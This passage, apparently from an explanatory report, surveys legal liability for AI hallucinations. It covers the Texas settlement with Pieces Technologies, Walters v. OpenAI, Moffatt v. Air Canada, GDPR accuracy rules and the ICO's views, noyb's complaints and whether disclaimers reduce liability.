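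Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figures. In *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it told The HIPAA Journal that the agreement never mentioned the safety of its products and dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates. It added that the industry had no common system for classifying the risk of hallucinations in hospital summaries. The lack of a standard makes a clear definition more important, because a hospital can't look up what "severe" means anywhere else.

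The two sides signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a settlement with no fine and no admission of fault, so no court decided whether the advertised rate was false. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agreement defines a hallucination as an output that is "incorrect or misleading". This definition is broad enough to include a summary that gives a doctor the wrong impression even though every sentence in it is true.

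Whenever Pieces advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that the company can instead hire an independent auditor, if the auditor's findings support the claim. An explanation of the metric might read: "A severe hallucination is a false or misleading statement that could change a patient's treatment. Physicians compared 3,000 randomly chosen summaries with the full records and found none." Unlike "<1 per 100,000", this gives a hospital a definition and a sample size that it can question.

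Pieces must also give customers documents that explain the product's intended purpose, the kinds of data or models used to train it, its known limitations and the misuses that make errors more likely. The documents must include the information users need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy". Such monitoring is useful because a hospital's patients and records may differ from those in the company's tests.

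The settlement sets no minimum accuracy, so Pieces could sell a much less accurate product if it described the accuracy honestly. Rangel (2024) reports in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the obligations last five years, until 2029. The agreement allows them to end earlier. The obligations bind only Pieces, but they show other companies what a state regulator may ask for.

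### Walters v. OpenAI and a reader who had been warned

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The lawsuit contained no such accusation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

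The court gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. The judge observed, in a passage quoted by the think tank AEI, that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period in question. Riehl had also seen general warnings about mistakes and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. He established within 90 minutes that the output was false.

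The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make false statements. The judge rejected that argument because it would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful the developer had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done, and he did not challenge the testimony of OpenAI's expert. As a public figure, he would also have had to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Finally, Walters had admitted that the statement caused him no actual loss.

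*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a case this weak is a poor guide to stronger ones. It also criticises the use of industry practice as a measure of care, because OpenAI is large enough to set that practice itself. The ruling comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. It also depends on what Riehl knew. A landlord who asked ChatGPT about a prospective tenant and had never known it to make a mistake might well believe a false accusation.

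### Moffatt v. Air Canada and a customer with no reason to check

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its rules did not allow applications after travel.

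In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer, even though the answer linked to a page with the correct rule. It found that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

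The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which occurs when a customer loses money by reasonably relying on untrue or misleading information that a business carelessly gave them. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is an even weaker precedent than *Walters*. The tribunal that decided it handles small claims and is not a court. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada's defence was also poor. The airline mentioned contract terms that might have protected it but never supplied them, so the tribunal did not decide whether they would have. It also did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may not have been generative AI.

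### Why the two results differ

*Walters* concerned harm to a third person, which depended on whether the reader believed the accusation, while *Moffatt* concerned harm to the user, who believed the answer and spent money because of it. The users also had different reasons to trust what they were told. A customer has every reason to think an airline knows its own refund rules, whereas Riehl was asking a general chatbot about a document it had told him it couldn't open.

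The online shop's assistant is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot. Under the tribunal's reasoning, a customer who relied on "You have until 30 April" would have a good claim if they would otherwise have returned the headphones by 2 April. A reply that only pointed to the returns policy would not support such a claim, because it is true and not misleading. But the tribunal's test also covers statements that are true but misleading. If a customer says the headphones are open and the assistant answers "2 April" without mentioning that the shop refuses opened ones, the customer could argue that the correct date was misleading.

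### False statements about people

Data protection law gives people a claim over inaccurate statements about them, whether or not a reader believed the statement or lost money. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has the same wording in the EU and the UK, requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate given what they use it for. The rule covers statements about identifiable people, such as a false claim that a customer has already had a refund, but normally not general errors such as a wrong returns deadline.

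The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, set out how it would apply this principle in its *Generative AI third call for evidence* of April 2024. The ICO distinguishes the legal principle from "statistical accuracy", which is how often a system's output is correct. The law does not require every output to be correct, and the accuracy needed depends on the system's purpose. A tool that helps game designers invent plots may attach made-up facts to real people, but one that summarises customers' complaints has to get the facts about each customer right.

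People may use a tool for something other than its intended purpose, so the ICO expects developers to tell users how accurate the tool is and what it is suitable for. It also expects developers to prevent unsuitable uses, for example through contract terms or by monitoring what people ask.

Some AI developers replied that the businesses and people who use a model are chiefly responsible for its accuracy, since they choose the purpose. A respondent from the financial sector put the main responsibility on developers. Developers also said they could not verify every personal fact in their training data. In *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, the ICO accepted that such checks have limits but still expects developers to understand how accurate their data is. The ICO kept its position largely unchanged in December 2024, though a court could interpret the law differently.

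In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Austria's data protection authority, citing the accuracy principle. It said that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the date. Birthdays are the kind of rarely repeated fact that Kalai and colleagues expect models to get wrong.

In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man as the convicted murderer of two of his sons, mixing the false story with true details such as his home town. noyb argued that a small notice about possible mistakes did not excuse this. The man had never agreed to such a notice, and a stranger who recognised the true details might have believed the rest.

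### Whether a disclaimer lowers the required accuracy

The best argument for disclaimers is that they let people use an imperfect tool sensibly. A writer who wants story ideas can accept errors that a doctor can't, and with a clear label, both know what they are getting. *Walters* and the ICO's focus on purpose both support this argument. If warnings had no legal effect, developers might withdraw tools that are useful despite their mistakes.

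However, a warning that applies to every answer doesn't tell the user which ones are wrong, and even the hedged answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment didn't make up for the assistant's mistakes. One law firm told the ICO that if disclaimers were enough to comply, developers might put less effort into accuracy. The settlement with Pieces only partly avoids that problem, because it requires the company to explain its error rate but not to lower it.

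In June 2026, a German court ruled that the AI summaries above Google's search results are Google's own content, and that a notice telling users to verify them did not protect the company from liability for false answers. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the court temporarily ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and that Google said it would appeal. The ruling conflicts with a broad reading of *Walters*, although the two courts applied different laws to different products.

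American courts may soon have to consider stronger claims than Walters's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine US defamation suits over AI output by June 2026. The latest two allege that AI summaries overstated accusations in published documents, not that the AI invented stories entirely, so they are disputes about faithfulness to the source.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company, alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI summary falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. It wants more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. If it can prove those cancellations, it will have evidence that Walters lacked, showing that people believed the false statement and that the plaintiff suffered a loss.

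In July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge denied Google's request to dismiss Robert Starbuck's defamation suit (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that she left the new questions about AI for later. The decision lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Google is liable.

Disclaimers may also protect AI companies less as AI improves. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects more users to treat answers as authoritative regardless of disclaimers. Defendants would then find it harder to argue that a reasonable reader wouldn't take an answer as fact. In England a claimant would still have to show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if only one person saw the answer and didn't believe it.

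Marketing can undermine a warning to check AI output by promising to save users that work. Pieces advertised that its software drafted notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", and its 2023 announcement claimed time savings of 30 minutes to two hours per shift. If the small print had told staff to check every summary against the full record, doing so would have used up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so the company could hardly have expected them to do it. The same applies to the legal research tools that sellers advertised as free of hallucinations.

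Product design affects expectations too. A confident answer in large type above a list of links looks like a conclusion, and a grey line beneath it saying "AI can make mistakes" is easy to miss. The ICO wants developers to research whether people use a system as its accuracy information instructs. A company that relies on "please verify" should measure how many users do. If only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, as Reeves reported, that instruction is unlikely to prevent many mistakes.
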